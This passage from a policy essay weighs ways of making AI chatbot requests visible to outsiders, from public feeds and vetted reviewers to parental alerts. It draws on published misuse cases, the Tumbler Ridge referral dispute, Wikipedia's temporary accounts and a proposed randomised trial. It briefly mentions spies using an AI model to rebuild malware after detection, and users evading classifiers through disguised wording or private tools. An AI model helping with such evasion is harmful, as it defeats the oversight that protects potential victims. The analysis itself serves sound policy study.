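The companies publish selected cases of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating-app fraud to the surveillance of dissidents. In one, Russian-speaking spies used Claude to run phishing campaigns and rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

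Making requests public would have been a poor defence against people like these. They would hardly have made requests where their victims could see them, and anyone who did see the requests could have copied their methods. Publishing users' names could also mislead onlookers. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the service had published names, the company might have been blamed for the attacks.

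Visible outputs can still help a provider find hidden requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank with an index praising Russia. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists open sources and outside partners among the ways the company's investigators find misuse.

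The cases that AI companies publish don't show how well private monitoring works overall. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, but we can't calculate what share it caught without knowing how many it missed. Anthropic describes its cases as notable examples rather than typical misuse.

### After the flag: Tumbler Ridge

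On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and staff had reviewed it. They saw no credible and imminent plan for violence, so they did not contact the police. The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

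Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the software flagged the conversations several times, and that employees debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against one. So the provider saw the warning signs but failed in deciding how to respond. If thousands of strangers had been able to read the chats, one of them might have called the police, but people might also have reported harmless users, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

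A narrower remedy is to let a few qualified outsiders review difficult cases. After meeting OpenAI, the minister said "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public safety in the spotlight*. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, describes reported talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told.

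OpenAI instead began by loosening its own criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company refers a case, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the account it banned in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges. A looser threshold should catch more real threats (higher recall) but also more people who pose no threat (probably lower precision). Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell how much either has changed.

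One referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his side of the conversation. If so, they saw his requests without the model's outputs and might have misread the conversation.

Outsiders have had trouble examining OpenAI's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September. Some of the shooter's chats reached the public through an American journalist. The province's privacy commissioner asked for records in February and later ordered the company to produce them. The company has gone to court to avoid complying, according to The Canadian Press'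 *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Reviewers with a standing right to see a sample of flagged cases would not have to start seeking access after a disaster.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing country-by-country figures for bans or referrals, so the reports may not show how good its judgement is.

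### Wikipedia's public log

Wikipedia is a well-known example of strangers policing a public log. Every edit immediately appears in a feed of recent changes and stays in the page's history. Volunteers patrol the feed, and a program called ClueBot NG automatically undoes obvious vandalism. A patroller who finds a bad edit can click the editor's name to see their other edits.

For most of Wikipedia's history, editing without an account publicly exposed the editor's IP address, which can reveal their rough location or employer. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, has replaced these addresses with temporary accounts, which reached the English edition in November 2025. An unregistered editor now gets an automatic name that lasts up to 90 days in the same browser. Anyone can see what that account has done, but only trusted editors who meet certain conditions can look up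 its IP address, and the software logs each lookup.

An AI service could borrow this arrangement by showing requests under short-lived names and keeping a log of who looks up the user. The log matters because reviewers can misuse their access. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Birnholtz and others in which people spied on a partner less when the partner could tell.

Other parts of Wikipedia's system would not carry over to image generators. A Wikipedia patroller who spots vandalism can undo it without asking the site's owner, whereas a person who reports a Grok image has to wait for X to act, and X has sometimes ignored such reports. Undoing an edit also repairs most of the damage, but taking down a fake nude does not remove the copies others have saved. Someone who wants a fake nude can also switch to a private tool, which a Wikipedia vandal cannot do.

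Even on Wikipedia, partial visibility makes evasion easier. Someone who clears their browser's cookies gets a new temporary name, and patrollers may no longer connect the old edits with the new ones.

### Five designs

The table compares five ways of showing requests to someone outside the provider. No trial has compared them, so the entries are judgements based on evidence from related settings.

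| Who sees what | Detection | Deterrence | Privacy | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees requests without names | Finds new kinds of abuse; misses patterns by one user | Weak unless the provider can trace reports | Clues in the text may identify people | Little reason to leave |
| Everyone sees a delayed sample | Measures how common misuse is; too late to stop it | Weak for one request, stronger for many | Leaves time to remove details | Repeat abusers can use several accounts |
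| Vetted reviewers see requests | Good, if they have time and context | Depends on whether users expect action | Small audience, bound to secrecy | Disguise or private tools |
| Outsiders see only flagged requests | Corrects false alarms; finds nothing the classifier missed | Moderate | Most requests stay private | Wording that avoids a flag |
| A parent, teacher or employer sees requests | Good for local problems | Probably the strongest | Worst for secrets from that person | Another account or phone |

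The service could publish requests without names, giving each a random number that only the provider can match to an account. An onlooker could then report a request and get its author banned without learning the author's identity, which would preserve part of the deterrent. Using a new number for each request would avoid the linking of searches that exposed Thelma Arnold in AOL's released data, but it would also hide repeat abusers from onlookers.

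**Delayed samples.** If the service publishes a random 1% of requests after a month, someone who makes one harmful request has a 1% chance of having it published, while someone who makes 50 has about a 40% chance of having at least one published. Sampling is therefore most likely to expose repeat abusers, but it deters them only if publication leads to a penalty.

A sample is better suited to measurement. In the example, outsiders who checked 10,000 random requests could estimate the 3% rate to within about a third of a percentage point. The public may not need to see the requests. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI companies analyse a small sample themselves and publish how often each kind of harm occurs, what they did about it and how well it worked. People would have more reason to trust these figures if an outside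 auditor could check part of the sample.

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a partial precedent for vetted reviewers. Under the Act, regulators appoint expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must prioritise their reports. These organisations have no general right to read private chats, so the Canadian proposal would go further. Reviewers would also need to be independent of the provider and have a way to publish their disagreements without exposing the users concerned.

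**Visibility after a flag.** In the example, publishing only flagged requests would keep 951,200 of the 1,000,000 requests private. But 19,400 of the 48,800 published requests would be harmless ones that were published because they looked harmful. Flagged requests are therefore suitable for confidential review but not for a public feed.

Reviewers who see only flagged requests can improve precision but not recall, so they should also read some unflagged ones. With a classifier that catches 98% of misuse, they would have to read about 1,600 unflagged requests to find one case it missed, compared with about 130 if it catches only 76%. Reviewers could therefore get some idea of how good the classifier is from the number of unflagged requests they read per missed case.

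Requests could be made visible only to people who know the user. A teacher may recognise the classmate in a picture a student requested, and the student may fear the teacher's reaction more than a ban. But visibility to people this close can also do the most damage. A parent may punish a son for asking whether he is gay, and an employer may read an employee's questions about pregnancy or a trade union. This design is also the easiest to evade, since users can open a separate account, as some of Song and colleagues' interviewees did.

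OpenAI has chosen a much narrower version for families. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and staff detect signs of acute distress. It shares only what the parents need to help. Under a similar rule for misuse, the company would tell a parent that a child had tried to make a fake nude, without revealing the child's other requests.

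### Accusations, harassment and copying

Partial visibility limits how many people can see a request but not what they do with it. In the example, 97 of the users' 247 reports are wrong. If onlookers can only notify the provider, a wrong report takes a reviewer a few minutes to check and perhaps worries the user who made the request. If onlookers can see that user's name, some may contact the user's school or employer before anyone has checked the request.

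People can also make false reports on purpose. Suppose 500 people who dislike an activist each report one of her harmless requests. The total rises from 247 reports to 747, and precision falls from 61% to 20%, so genuine reports wait longer. OpenAI's rules allow it to act against people who submit manifestly unfounded complaints. These rules may discourage a persistent individual more than a crowd whose members each complain once.

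A published request can teach others how to misuse a model even with every name removed, so preventing copying requires a different precaution. Fontana and colleagues faced this problem when they published their findings, so they described types of request in general terms and left out the original conversations and images. A service could similarly publish the number of attempts of each kind and share the exact wording only with reviewers and other providers.

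Data-protection law further limits the options, at least in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a request is still personal data after a code replaces the username if the provider or somebody else can reasonably trace it to a person. Article 25 requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A chatbot that made requests public by default would be hard to reconcile with that rule, even if it warned users prominently.

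The regulation sets stricter conditions for information about health, religion and sex life, and for records of criminal offences. These conditions would affect a public list of people accused of making NSII. The regulation also protects anyone identified in a request, including people who never used the service. Confidential review is easier to defend than publication because the company can limit what the data is used for, who sees it and how long reviewers keep it. The review still needs a legal basis, and users need to know about it.

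### A trial that could answer the question

A randomised trial is still needed to test whether an audience deters misuse, as opposed to helping people detect it. A service with public requests could run one without taking privacy away from anyone. Midjourney, for example, could hold a lottery for free Stealth mode among members who volunteer, then compare the winners with the losers.

A fuller trial would divide consenting volunteers into three groups, whose requests would be private, public without a name, or public under an account name. All three groups would use the same model and filters and see the same notice that the company monitors requests. Any difference between the groups would come from the audience or the names rather than from a reminder about the rules.

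The trial would have to protect potential victims. The service could refuse harmful requests in every group but still count them, hide the names of anyone mentioned in a public request, and withhold the images. These protections would make the trial less realistic, because some people on X apparently wanted the victim and her followers to see the result. No ethical trial could allow that, so its results would be weak evidence about services that publish the image under the victim's own post.

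Researchers should assign whole feeds, rather than individuals, to each condition because users may copy what they see. With separate feeds of about 100 people, one bad example could spread within a feed without affecting other feeds. Assigning whole feeds requires more participants, however. If about 4% of users make NSII, as in Fontana and colleagues' data, a trial that assigned individuals would need about 5,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%. Assigning feeds of 100 would roughly double that to 10,500 per group if members of the same feed behaved slightly alike (a correlation of 0.01).

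Reviewers who do not know which group a request came from should count harmful requests separately from lawful but sensitive ones. They should also read a random sample of unflagged requests to catch disguised misuse. The analysis must include anyone who quits after learning that their requests will be public. Otherwise, the public group would look better simply because its most worried members had left.

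The hardest part is following people to other tools. Some volunteers might agree to share records from other services or answer an anonymous survey. Suppose the trial produced these invented results:

| Requests per 1,000 people | Private group | Public group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, on the service | 60 | 40 |
| Harmful, on other tools | 10 | 22 |
| Harmful, total | 70 | 62 |
| Lawful but sensitive, on all tools | 500 | 430 |

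The service would record 20 fewer harmful requests, a drop of a third. But 12 of those moved to other tools, so visibility prevented only 8. It also led users to abandon 70 lawful requests entirely.

The trial should last several months, since people may stop noticing an audience that never reacts. Moderators could also answer public reports within an hour on some feeds and within a week on others, to test whether people respond to being seen or to the expectation that somebody will act.

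The trial would measure the effect on ordinary and occasional users much better than on committed abusers, because committed abusers would be the least likely to volunteer or to admit what they made elsewhere.
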